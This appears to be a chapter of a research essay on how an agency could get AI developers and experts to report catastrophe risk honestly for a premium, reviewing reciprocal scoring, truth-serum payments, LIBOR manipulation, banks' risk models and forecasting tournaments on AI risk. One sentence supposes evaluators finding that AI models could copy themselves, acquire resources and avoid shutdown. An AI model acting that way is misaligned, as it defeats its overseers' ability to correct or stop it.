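In reciprocal scoring, the organiser divides forecasters with good track records into two teams that don't communicate, and pays each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to research the question carefully, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same.

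In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) use an example to explain why this might fail. Three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say 500 million after serious modelling, 100 million after a quick search, or zero after no work. Each of these is an equilibrium. But if everyone knows that at least one of them always works hard, and expects hard work to lead them all to the same number, only the careful answer is still an equilibrium.

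Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers they would soon know. In June 2021, they asked people recruited through the survey site Prolific to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid cases, oil prices and the temperature in Sydney. They had 1,284 participants after excluding people who failed attention checks, rushed or gave inconsistent answers. Each received $5 and gave a best estimate and a range for every question.

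Karger and colleagues randomly divided these people into three groups. They offered one group $100 prizes for the five people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes. They offered another the same prizes for the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In the third group, they picked the five winners at random. The error scores below are relative to the third group's average, and lower scores are better.

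| Group | People | Median error, best estimate | Median error, whole range | Median time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

Both scored groups clearly did better than the unscored one. The two scored groups' best estimates were about equally accurate, but the group scored against outcomes did slightly better across the whole range, a statistically significant difference. A catastrophe insurer cares most about the extremes of that range.

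The trial differed from true reciprocal scoring because participants predicted the forecasts of an expert panel that the researchers had described as very accurate, while the experts predicted the outcomes and had nothing to gain by matching the participants. Lehmann therefore thinks the trial tested something closer to scoring against a trusted estimate. The researchers also told participants that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible, much like the promise in the truth-serum studies, but asked the unscored group to answer as they would in a conversation with friends. Some of the improvement may have come from these instructions rather than from the payment rule.

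### Agreement between teams

Karger and colleagues tried the full method in August 2020 with two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters. Over two weeks, the teams estimated how many Americans would die of Covid with and without 13 policies, such as a mask mandate or a three-week stay-at-home order. Nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy the government did not adopt, so the researchers paid people according to how close their estimates were to the other team's median. The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020.

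However, their forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, but the actual number was almost 317,000 by the end of September. The typical forecaster had given only a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths. This is one outcome from a highly unusual year, but it shows that skilled forecasters who know their pay depends on agreement can agree on a figure less than half the true one. An agency that relied on such a figure would charge less than half the right premium.

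Agreement with published research may not mean much either. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* is enthusiastic about the method overall, but notes that forecasters could match the research on Covid policies by repeating the results of the best paper they found. Two teams could also match each other by repeating the same paper.

After the Covid tournament, 19 of the 21 participants completed an anonymous survey. Seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, deviating by about 15% on average. All seven had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even where they thought it might be wrong. Three had suspected they knew something the other team didn't.

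A developer would often be in that last position, and it would earn the most by leaving out what only it knows. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But outsiders can't find a test result that exists only on a developer's servers, however large the team.

Reciprocal scoring therefore suits the independent experts in Trout's survey better than the developers. It can give experts a reason to study public evidence carefully, and the organisers of a later tournament on existential risk used it for that purpose. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership anonymous so that friends on opposite teams can't coordinate, but a handful of developers would all know who the others were.

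### Rare events and markets without outcomes

Most of these experiments asked about fairly ordinary quantities, but the premium depends on small probabilities. Atanasov and colleagues (2025) compared ways of scoring forecasts of unlikely events. One was proxy scoring, which treats other people's combined forecast as the outcome. According to Lehmann, proxy scoring made forecasts significantly more accurate than offering no incentive, and worked about as well as scoring against the actual outcome with the quadratic rule.

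This is encouraging because people seem to have tried harder once somebody was scoring them, even though the quadratic rule pays little for accuracy about small probabilities. The result probably applies more to independent experts than to developers, who would have a financial reason to give a lower estimate.

Atanasov and colleagues also found that respondents took twice as long to give a probability through a list of yes-or-no choices as to type in a number, and that more of them dropped out when given the list. Peer betting accepts only yes-or-no answers, so an agency that used it to elicit probabilities would need such a list for every disaster scenario.

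Experiments on prediction markets that close without an outcome have had results similar to those of the reciprocal scoring trial, but their designs were weaker. In a 2020 study by Ahlstrom-Vij, participants traded with play money on the share of black balls in an urn. A market that paid out at its own closing price was as accurate as one that paid out on the true share. But few participants passed the comprehension check, so many in the first market may not have realised that its payouts didn't depend on the true share. Slamka and colleagues (2012) tested three such markets with only 78 people in total, and none did better than chance on yes-or-no questions. In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) compared prediction markets with peer prediction on a public polling website and found that the two performed similarly.

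### Why a company would not take the promise on trust

After reviewing more than 25 payment rules, Lehmann concluded in May 2025 that he could not yet recommend their use in science, policy or business. He thinks the evidence is too sparse and too weak, mainly because the rules are so complicated. Participants struggle to follow a rule when researchers explain it in full, but without a full explanation the experiment tests only the promise that honest answers earn more. He also thinks that simply asking people, with no special incentive, mostly works fine and is the standard a rule has to beat.

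Crowdworkers who are told that honesty pays have little reason to check, because a mistake might cost them 50 cents. The rule's complexity would matter less to a developer, which can hire economists to study it. But those economists would also see that the promise holds only under conditions that developers don't meet. They could calculate what the company would earn by reporting a low risk along with its rivals, including the saving on its premium.

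The company's lawyers would also ask for the formula. A government could hardly make a company accept payments and charges worth billions of dollars under a secret rule, and once it published the rule, it could no longer rely on intimidation. Lehmann worries that respondents will stop trusting researchers if they discover that the promise isn't fully true. Developers could discover this every year by comparing their payments with their answers.

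Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, tested how well the payments under various rules reflect the quality of each person's reports. They used simulations and real data from courses in which students grade one another's work. Most rules did poorly, and the ones that best reflected quality were also highly vulnerable to strategic reporting. Adding a statistical model of how students grade improved some rules in both respects. An agency would struggle to build such a model for AI catastrophes because it has so few past reports to learn from. Without one, a developer that honestly reported an alarm could easily earn less than a rival that hadn't run any tests.

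The promise might work better on a developer's employees if the agency questioned and paid them personally. They would be answering for themselves, like the people in the experiments, and the psychologists' admissions of questionable research practices show that the method can have at least a small effect on professionals. None of these experiments tested how a company answers, and a company's answer may pass through lawyers and finance staff whose job is to protect the company from unnecessary costs.

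Most of the experiments also asked about facts that the researchers could check or had invented, such as a made-up name or the temperature on a certain day. The researchers needed such facts to measure honesty, but a developer's probability of catastrophe is a judgement, and people can shade a judgement much more easily than a fact without feeling dishonest.

A test with larger stakes would be more informative. *Paying for the Truth* describes an experiment in India in which researchers told farmers that they would award cash prizes based on the farmers' reports about their neighbours.

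## Field evidence from people and firms with money at stake

Natalia Rigol and Benjamin Roth, who worked on that experiment, then ran a larger one with Reshmaan Hussam in the Indian city of Amravati. The new experiment, reported in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2022), tested whether people rank their neighbours honestly when a cash grant depends on the rankings, and whether truth-serum payments help.

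### Ranking the neighbours in Amravati

The experiment involved 1,345 owners of very small businesses, such as tailors and grocers, in groups of about five neighbours. Each group came to a town hall, where everyone sat behind a privacy screen and ranked all the group's members, including themselves, on measures such as household income, assets and expected profits. The researchers then held a lottery in each group for one or two grants of $100, about a third more than the average business earned in a month. Everyone started with 20 tickets.

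Half the groups believed that their rankings were only for research. The other half learned that whoever their group ranked highest on a question would get extra tickets. Separately, half the groups received payments under the robust Bayesian truth serum, Witkowski and Parkes's rule for small groups. The researchers told these groups that people who reported their true beliefs would earn an extra 100 rupees on average, about two-thirds of a day's wage. In some groups, members also had to show one another their rankings.

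To measure accuracy, Hussam and colleagues compared the rankings with what people had said about their own finances in an earlier survey. When nothing was at stake, a person who stood ten percentiles higher in her neighbours' rankings stood 2.4 percentiles higher in the survey. Putting grants at stake reduced this to about 1.7, making the rankings 30% less informative. People favoured relatives and close friends.

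The payments more than doubled the accuracy of people's rankings of others in groups that had grants at stake and answered in private. On average across private and public groups, the payments restored nearly all the accuracy lost when grants were at stake, although this estimate narrowly missed statistical significance. Showing people one another's rankings made no clear difference once grants were at stake.

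But the payments didn't make people's rankings of themselves more accurate. This counts against Trout's idea of paying a developer enough to be honest about its own risk, and is somewhat more encouraging for asking developers about their rivals. The researchers also found that adding people's rankings of themselves to the group average didn't significantly improve its predictions, even with no grants at stake. An agency might therefore lose little by leaving out a developer's own estimate, if the developer's rivals knew it as well as these neighbours knew each other.

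On average, participants reported visiting another member of their group 22 times in the previous month, and more than half regularly discussed private family or business matters with at least one other member. Rival AI developers see far less of one another, so they probably know less about one another than the participants did.

The stakes were also tiny. The researchers awarded one extra ticket per question. In a group of five with one grant, that raised a person's chance of winning from 20% to 20.8%, which was worth about 48 rupees. The truth serum paid an average of 25 rupees per question. Participants didn't know how many extra tickets they could win, so they may have imagined larger stakes, but the payment was comparable to what they could actually gain by lying. For a developer that could save $1 billion by hiding an alarm, a comparable payment would be hundreds of millions of dollars.

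Participants also had little chance to collude. They didn't know what the meeting was about until they arrived, they answered behind screens, and they did the exercise only once. Developers would have more chance to collude, because they would know the questions in advance and meet again every year.

The researchers didn't explain the payment rule, so their experiment, like the online studies, mostly tested the effect of promising people that honesty pays. Hussam and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how people would behave after learning the rule from experience. *Paying for the Truth* is reassuring on this point because it found that honest answers did maximise respondents' expected payments under the same rule, given what they believed about one another.

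The experiment gives little evidence that an agency could limit exaggeration by making developers rank their rivals instead of estimating each one's risk, even though no developer can rank every rival as the most dangerous. Participants ranked the members of their group and also judged which fifth of the wider community each member belonged in. The researchers found no significant difference in how much the stakes distorted the two kinds of answer.

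Masetto and Ubfal reproduced the main findings in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs* and found one minor coding error, which affected a comparison between the neighbours' rankings and ordinary data on each household and business. After the correction, the ordinary data predicted who would profit most from a grant better than the rankings alone, though using both still worked best. The correction doesn't change the results on lying and payments.

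### LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was closer to Trout's survey, because a small panel of large companies reported on themselves. Every working day, each bank on the panel stated the rate at which it could borrow from other banks without collateral. The administrator threw out the highest and lowest quarters and averaged the rest. Coulter, Shapiro and Zimmerman (2017), in *A Mechanism for LIBOR*, cite an estimate that more than $300 trillion of loans and derivatives used the result. A bank could therefore profit from moving LIBOR very slightly. On $100 billion of contracts, a hundredth of a percentage point is worth $10 million a year.

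Dropping the highest and lowest reports protects the average against one extreme report, but a bank can still move it with a small lie. Suppose eight banks have honest rates of 3.01%, 3.02% and so on to 3.08%. The administrator drops the two highest and two lowest and averages the rest, so LIBOR is 3.045%. If the bank at 3.06% reports 3.02% instead, LIBOR falls to 3.035%. If the banks at 3.04% and 3.05% also report 3.02%, it falls to 3.0225%.

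The first bank would gain nothing more by reporting 3.00%, because the administrator would discard that figure and the average would still be 3.035%, and the more extreme lie would be easier to catch. Dishonest reports should therefore cluster around the trimming cutoffs, and Snider and Youle found this pattern in the actual LIBOR data.

Kuo, Skeie and Vickery compared LIBOR with independent measures of what banks paid to borrow. They found that LIBOR was lower than these measures at the height of the financial crisis, although they had expected it to be higher. Youle estimated that manipulation lowered LIBOR by 0.08 percentage points between 2007 and 2009.

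Banks had two reasons to lie in their LIBOR submissions. Traders whose profits depended on LIBOR asked the colleagues responsible for the submissions to shift them in the traders' favor, and those colleagues often agreed. British regulators found more than 1,000 improper submissions by UBS acting alone, and other cases involved several banks working together. During the crisis, banks also wanted to hide how risky other lenders thought they were, because the administrator published each bank's rate immediately. A later reform delayed publication by three months, which weakened the second motive.

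By January 2017, the Libor scandal had led to more than $9 billion in fines, including $3.5 billion for Deutsche Bank and $1.5 billion for UBS. One trader received an 11-year prison sentence, but Britain's Supreme Court quashed his conviction in 2025. It ruled that the trial judge was wrong to tell jurors that a rate chosen with trading profits in mind could not be an honest answer, because that was for them to decide. A prosecutor who accused an AI developer of lying about a probability would find dishonesty even harder to prove, because a far wider range of answers could be honest.

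LIBOR shows that large, closely supervised companies will misreport figures about themselves, sometimes in collusion, when enough money is at stake. Developers would be harder to deal with than the banks in one respect, because they would all want low premiums. Some banks gained from a high rate and others from a low one, so their lies partly cancelled out. Two of the studies that Coulter and colleagues cite recommend using the median report to reduce manipulation, but as with rivals' reports, that works only if most reports are honest.

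### A mechanism that makes banks lend at the rates they state

Coulter and colleagues propose a way to make the banks police one another. It has five steps:

1. The administrator announces how it will calculate fines.
2. Banks borrow as usual, and the administrator sets LIBOR at the average rate on their actual loans.
3. The administrator then asks each bank for the lowest rate at which it would lend a fixed sum to each of the others.
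4. For each borrower, the administrator draws a rate at random. If any banks were willing to lend to that borrower at the drawn rate or less, it picks one of them, which must make the loan at the drawn rate.
5. The administrator fines any bank whose actual loans in step 2 were far from a comparison rate, which it calculates from the other banks' answers and possibly their loans. The fine rises with the square of the gap.

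The bank in step 4 actually lends to the administrator, which repays only if the named borrower would have repaid. This gives every bank a reason to answer honestly. Suppose a bank would break even by lending to a rival at 4%. If it says 5% and the administrator draws 4.5%, it misses a profitable loan. If it says 3% and the administrator draws 3.5%, it may have to lend at a loss. The answers don't enter LIBOR, so the bank can't use them to move it.

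Coulter and colleagues show that the resulting rate is right on average, though individual banks can still manipulate their loans a little. They assume that banks know one another's borrowing costs. They limit the size of the fines, partly because a regulator might forbid a fine that could bankrupt a bank, and they acknowledge that banks could still collude. When banks make too few loans to set a benchmark, as happened on some days in 2012, the administrator could use the answers from step 3 instead.

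No administrator appears to have tried the mechanism. Regulators tied LIBOR more closely to actual transactions and eventually phased it out. The last panel of banks submitting dollar rates closed in June 2023.

An agency could copy the idea by asking developer B for the lowest price at which it would insure a small share of developer A's catastrophe losses, and sometimes requiring B to provide that insurance. If the share is a thousandth of a $1 trillion loss and B believes the annual risk is 1%, B breaks even at $10 million a year. Large developers could pay the $1 billion claim if they survived the catastrophe, so this avoids some of the problems with scoring forecasts against outcomes.

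However, the incentive is far too weak if B's answer also helps set A's premium. Suppose the agency draws a price at random between zero and $50 million, and B claims to need $20 million instead of $10 million. B has a one-in-five chance of missing a deal worth an average of $5 million, so the lie costs it $1 million on average. If B's answer has a third of the weight in A's premium and B gains 10 cents for each extra dollar A pays, the lie earns B about $330 million. Coulter and colleagues largely avoid this conflict because they set LIBOR from real loans and normally use the answers only to detect manipulation. Developers make no transactions that reveal the price of catastrophe risk, so the agency would have to set the premium from their answers.

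### Banks' own risk models

Trout's premium works much like the international Basel capital rules for banks. These rules require a bank to fund part of its business with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors do. Riskier assets require more of this capital, and large banks may measure the risk with their own models. A bank that reports lower risk can therefore hold less capital, just as a developer that reported lower risk would pay a lower premium.

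A bank reports a trading loss that it expects to exceed only rarely. Under the usual 99% standard, actual losses should exceed that figure on about one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year. If they exceed it more often, that suggests the bank reported too little risk.

*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that banks violate their self-reported risk levels substantially more often after their capital falls. The first draft, from 2014, estimated that a fall of one standard deviation led to three times as many violations in the following quarter. Underreporting was worse at banks with large trading operations and when the financial system was under stress.

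Bad luck could produce a similar pattern, since a bank in a turbulent market may both lose capital and suffer unexpected losses. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues used a feature of the Basel rules that makes the expected benefit of underreporting jump at a certain point. Their results supported the explanation that banks underreported deliberately to save capital. If AI developers behave the same way, those shortest of money will understate their risk the most, and they are also the least able to pay for a catastrophe.

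Loans allow a more direct comparison, because several banks often lend to one company together and each estimates the chance that it will default. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same borrower. This held even after they accounted for lasting differences between banks, such as some always being more optimistic. The effect was larger for loans that were big, risky or hard for outsiders to assess, all of which apply in the extreme to an AI catastrophe.

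In an earlier working paper, Plosser and Santos put the difference in average default probability across a bank's loans at up to one percentage point. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained the loans' interest rates less well, which suggests that the estimates contained less information. So an agency couldn't fix the problem just by adding a standard correction to every low estimate.

Some of the disagreement between banks is not strategic. In *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, Firestone and Rezende (2013) compared nine large American banks and found that their default estimates for the same loans varied widely, but only a few banks were systematically high or low. This is compatible with strategic reporting, because a bank might understate risk only when it is short of capital. But it also means that a low estimate alone is poor evidence of dishonesty.

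Germany's introduction of model-based capital rules offers the clearest evidence that banks knowingly understated risk. In a working paper, Behn and colleagues found that banks' own estimates understated actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. A developer that understated a 1% catastrophe risk by that much would halve or eliminate its premium. When the same company had loans under both the old and new rules in the same year, banks reported a lower chance of default on the loans under the new rules but charged higher interest on them. They apparently priced the loans using a more realistic estimate of the risk than the one they gave the regulator.

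The published version, *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022), adds that banks underreported more when they gained more from it, as the theory of reporting under a financial stake predicts. It also finds that large banks benefited at the expense of small ones. The new rules cost a lot to follow, so mainly large banks adopted them and then expanded their lending. An AI scheme that rewarded sophisticated risk reports could similarly favour developers with large compliance departments.

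A bank can achieve this without entering a false number. Its modellers choose the simulation method, the length of time over which to measure losses and how many years of past prices to use, and they can defend each choice on its own. Developers estimating catastrophe risk would have even more freedom, since there is no agreed method.

### Checking the answers afterwards

In every one of these cases, someone could eventually compare the reports with something else.

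| What respondents reported | What others could compare it with | When |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' income, profits and assets | Earlier survey answers and surveyors' checks of assets | Immediately |
| A bank's borrowing cost | Rates on actual loans | The same day, if there were any loans |
| Trading risk | Daily profits and losses | Within months |
| Chance that a borrower will default | Other lenders' estimates, then actual defaults | Immediately, then over a year or more |
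| Chance of an AI catastrophe | Other people's estimates | No useful check before a catastrophe |

The volume of data matters as much as the delay. If a bank predicts that 1% of its 10,000 loans will default and 2% do, it has 200 defaults instead of 100, which chance can't explain in an ordinary year. But even 30 years without a catastrophe would hardly distinguish a 1% annual risk from a 2% one. The clusters in the LIBOR data were visible because 16 banks reporting every working day produce about 4,000 figures a year, whereas six developers answering one question a year would produce only six.

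The banks with little capital understated their trading losses even though they knew that someone could check, because a trading desk's losses appear in its accounts the next day. A developer would have at least as much to gain by underreporting and much less reason to fear being found out.

That leaves an agency with Plosser and Santos's method of comparing different respondents' estimates of the same risk. It could ask every developer and independent expert about the same disaster, then check whether the companies that most need a low premium give lower estimates. But with only six developers, the agency could easily mistake an honest difference of opinion for a lie, especially since people who have no premium to pay already disagree about AI risk far more than banks disagree about a borrower.

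## Surveys of AI risk and the problem of sincere disagreement

Honest people can give different estimates of AI risk because they have seen different evidence or started from different beliefs. An agency can combine different evidence. In the running example, both developers start at 20%, so the agency can infer each test's result from their answers. A developer who answers 47% saw an alarm, and one who answers 9% saw a quiet test. One alarm and one quiet test together give an estimate of 25%, while two alarms give 75%.

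Now suppose neither developer has run a test. One says 47% because it expects powerful new technology to go wrong, and the other says 9% because it thinks the world changes slowly. The agency's formula would still produce 25%, even though there is no evidence to combine. If both said 47% on instinct, the formula would produce 75%. The agency sees only the numbers, so it can't tell whether they are based on tests or instinct.

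The self-resolving market designed by Srinivasan and colleagues has the same weakness. If a sceptic moves the forecast from 80% to 30% because she has always doubted that AI is dangerous, everyone after her will think she has seen strong evidence that the risk is low.

An agency could test for a common prior in a pilot survey. If respondents share one and interpret evidence in the same way, people who give the same answer should also make the same prediction about how everyone else will answer. Lehmann says the Bayesian truth serum makes this easy to check but that no study has reported doing so. He adds that public data from other forecasting studies often show very different priors.

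### The pessimist who knows she is in the minority

A developer that has seen a warning sign will think it more likely that other developers have seen one too, so a truth serum can reward it for reporting honestly. But someone whose pessimism comes from her starting beliefs has no reason to think her counterpart at another company shares them.

Suppose the agency asks the safety chiefs of two developers whether the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1% or more. It uses the peer prediction payments from the running example, with "yes" in place of "alarm". One chief believes the risk is 5%, but she knows that few people in the industry agree with her, and she sees only a 10% chance that her counterpart will say yes. She expects about $91,000 if she says yes and $111,000 if she says no, so she expects to lose about $20,000 by answering honestly. Honesty would maximize her expected payment only if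 she saw at least a one-in-three chance that her counterpart would say yes.

The Bayesian truth serum rewards a sincere pessimist only if the group underestimates how many pessimists there are. Suppose 10% of a large group answer "yes" when asked whether catastrophe is likely. If everyone predicted 10%, both answers score zero, so a pessimist gains nothing by being honest. If pessimists are so vocal that the group predicted 15%, "yes" scores ln(0.10/0.15) = −0.41 and "no" scores ln(0.90/0.85) = 0.06. If the group predicted less than 10%, "yes" scores above zero, but an optimist could get the same score by pretending to be a pessimist.

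### Positions everyone already knows

Public statements can reveal as much as a poll, and Trout's ban on polling doesn't cover them. Under peer prediction, if a rival is almost sure that Anthropic's answer will match Amodei's public estimate of 25%, it earns most by giving the same answer, whatever its own tests showed. Under the Bayesian truth serum, if everyone's position were known, all respondents would correctly predict the share giving each answer and every answer would score zero, so a developer would have only its premium to consider.

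Someone's published estimate of the risk from AI in general leaves some doubt about what they would estimate for one company's models next year. But it also makes it awkward for them to report a different number. A chief executive who has publicly warned of a 25% risk would find it hard to tell the government 1%, even if new evidence had changed his mind.

Independent experts' views are public too. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a large panel of AI experts several times a year and publishes the results. Trout's ban wouldn't stop this, because it covers only polls by participants. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of industry leaders' public warnings about imminent superintelligence. A leader who sincerely believes those warnings therefore holds an unusual view and is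 in much the same position as the pessimistic safety chief.

### The 2022 tournament

The best-known evidence on disagreement about AI risk comes from the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part, and about 30 of the experts specialised in AI. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes four stages: participants made forecasts alone, discussed them with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts, debated in mixed groups, and finally saw the other groups' arguments. They could revise their forecasts after each discussion and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

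The table gives the median forecasts for AI. "Catastrophe" means that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

People usually quote the eightfold gap in forecasts of extinction by 2100. An agency that revised its premium every year would care more about the short-term forecasts, where the gap is much wider.

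Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. If the groups had differed only in their evidence, the discussion should have brought them together. Karger and colleagues suggest that people may look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk that the outcome will soon embarrass them.

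Forecasts on other subjects also point to different starting beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and biological risks. A general belief that the world is fragile would raise all three estimates, while a private test of an AI model would hardly make someone more worried about nuclear war.

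The experts were also an unusual group. According to the full report, as quoted by a commenter on the announcement, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk very seriously. Another commenter points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been especially open to unusual ideas.

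The wording of a question can matter even more than the choice of experts. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, but the tournament hadn't tested this. If wording changed experts' answers tenfold, the premium would also change tenfold.

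### Does predicting other people show good judgement?

For questions about the years after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, so participants also predicted one another's forecasts. Those who did this best were less worried about AI. According to Hadshar, the median estimate of extinction risk by 2100 was 3% among all AI experts but 0.24% among the top fifth, and 0.38% among all superforecasters but 0.088% among their top fifth.

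One explanation is that good judges of other people's views are also good judges of risk. There is some evidence that people who score well on this measure make better short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether this holds over decades. The sample is also small, with only five people in the top fifth of AI experts.

The superforecasters may have known one another better. They beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. As Hadshar notes, superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts.

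People with extreme views may also be worse at predicting other people's answers. Karger and colleagues found that those most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. This could make a truth serum work better at first, because a pessimist who expects many others to share her view also expects to be rewarded for honesty. But her answer would turn out to be rarer than she expected, and her prediction would score badly. After a few yearly surveys, she might learn to give the majority's answer or, if she were an independent expert, stop taking part.

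### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to find out why the two groups disagreed. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said that their changes were unrelated to the project's arguments.

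Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said he saw no evidence that the two sides would have agreed after 1,000 hours.

Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was an independent evaluator, such as METR, finding that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. On average, participants expected that learning whether one of the best of these events had happened would close only about 5% of the gap in their estimates. So even if an agency got every developer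 to reveal its test results, most of the disagreement would probably remain.

The two sides agreed much more about the distant future. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the worried group saw a 40% chance of some very bad outcome from AI, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. They disagreed mainly about when such an outcome would happen, and a yearly premium depends heavily on that timing.

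The initial 250-fold gap overstates ordinary disagreement because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly. But the result does show that two groups of thoughtful people can study the same arguments and remain more than a hundredfold apart.

### The 2026 panel

The institute's expert panel provides more recent forecasts. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. The latest results on catastrophe come from a survey held between 19 May and 10 June 2026.

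The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports close agreement between experts and superforecasters on smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster's estimate was higher, at 70%, and the general public's was 35%.

Experts' estimates of the risk of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity depended heavily on how fast AI advances. The median expert put the risk by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. By 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%. Some of the disagreement about catastrophe may therefore be about the speed of progress, which an agency can observe. The agency could ask for a separate estimate for each scenario and set the premium once it knew which scenario was closer to what had happened.

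An agency would probably get more consistent answers about a $100 billion loss than about human extinction, and the government could pay for the smaller loss. But the panel's question is only a rough guide, because an accident that killed 50 people might cost far less than $100 billion.

Questions about other people's answers can confuse even specialists. According to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its first report on the panel after an error involving a question framed as a prediction about other panelists. A truth serum requires every respondent to keep her own belief separate from her prediction of what others believe.

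### Payment rules that allow different starting beliefs

Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, solve part of the problem by asking each respondent to predict what a peer will observe, once before she sees her own evidence and once after. The agency running the survey infers what she saw from the direction in which her forecast moved, and it scores both forecasts with a proper scoring rule.

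Suppose a pessimist initially believes that 80% of models are dangerous and an optimist believes that 5% are. With the tests in the running example, seeing an alarm raises the pessimist's forecast that her peer will also see one from 60% to 67%, and the optimist's from about 23% to 28%. Their forecasts stay far apart, but both rise, so the agency learns that both saw an alarm. Neither has to know what the other believes for this to work.

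The agency has to get the first forecast before the evidence arrives. A travel site can do this by asking customers when they book and again after their stay. An agency could do the same for a scheduled safety test, but not for a missing filter that a developer discovered last month. The method also works only when there are two possible observations, such as "alarm" and "no alarm".

*Simple bets to elicit private signals* (Baillon and Xu, 2021) uses comparisons instead. A respondent can bet on whether a model she knows about will be rated better or worse than a model chosen at random. If she has seen an alarm, she should bet that her model will be rated worse. If she is only pessimistic in general, she has no reason to make that bet, because she expects bad ratings for both models.

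Respondents still have to agree that two people's evidence about the same model is more alike than evidence about different models, though they can disagree about how much. *Simple bets to elicit private signals* also acknowledges that its results don't rule out other equilibria, so developers might still settle on dishonest answers. The agency would need many comparable models. Lehmann notes that the method handles only yes-or-no answers.

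*Peer Truth Serum* (2017) describes another rule that can sometimes work without a common prior, but only if each respondent thinks her own observation is the one a peer is most likely to share. A pessimist who knows she is in the minority doesn't meet this condition.

The agency can't use any of these methods to decide how high the premium should be. Witkowski and Parkes's rule shows only which way the evidence moved people, and Baillon and Xu's bets show only which models look worse than others. An agency could use the bets to divide a total charge among developers, but it would need another way to set the total.

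### One premium from estimates a hundredfold apart

Suppose 11 honest experts estimate the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss. Six say 0.03% and five say 3%. The agency could base the premium on the mean, median or geometric mean of their estimates. The table shows the resulting premium in billions of dollars, and how it changes if one of the six optimists gives a different answer.

| Method | Original answers | One optimist says 3% | One optimist says 0.0003% |
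|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.8 | 16.5 | 13.8 |
| Median | 0.3 | 30 | 0.3 |
| Geometric mean | 2.4 | 3.7 | 1.6 |

If the agency thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, it should use the mean, because the premium is supposed to equal the expected loss. A developer also gains little by understating the risk under the mean. An optimistic developer that lowers its estimate from 0.03% to 0.0003% reduces the premium by only about $27 million. But a developer that says 50% raises the premium to $59 billion, so the mean is a poor choice if developers want to raise their rivals' fees.

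The median suits a question on which most people are roughly right and a few are wildly wrong. Here the experts form two camps, so the premium rises a hundredfold when one person changes sides. Developers would have a strong reason to lobby over who sits on the panel.

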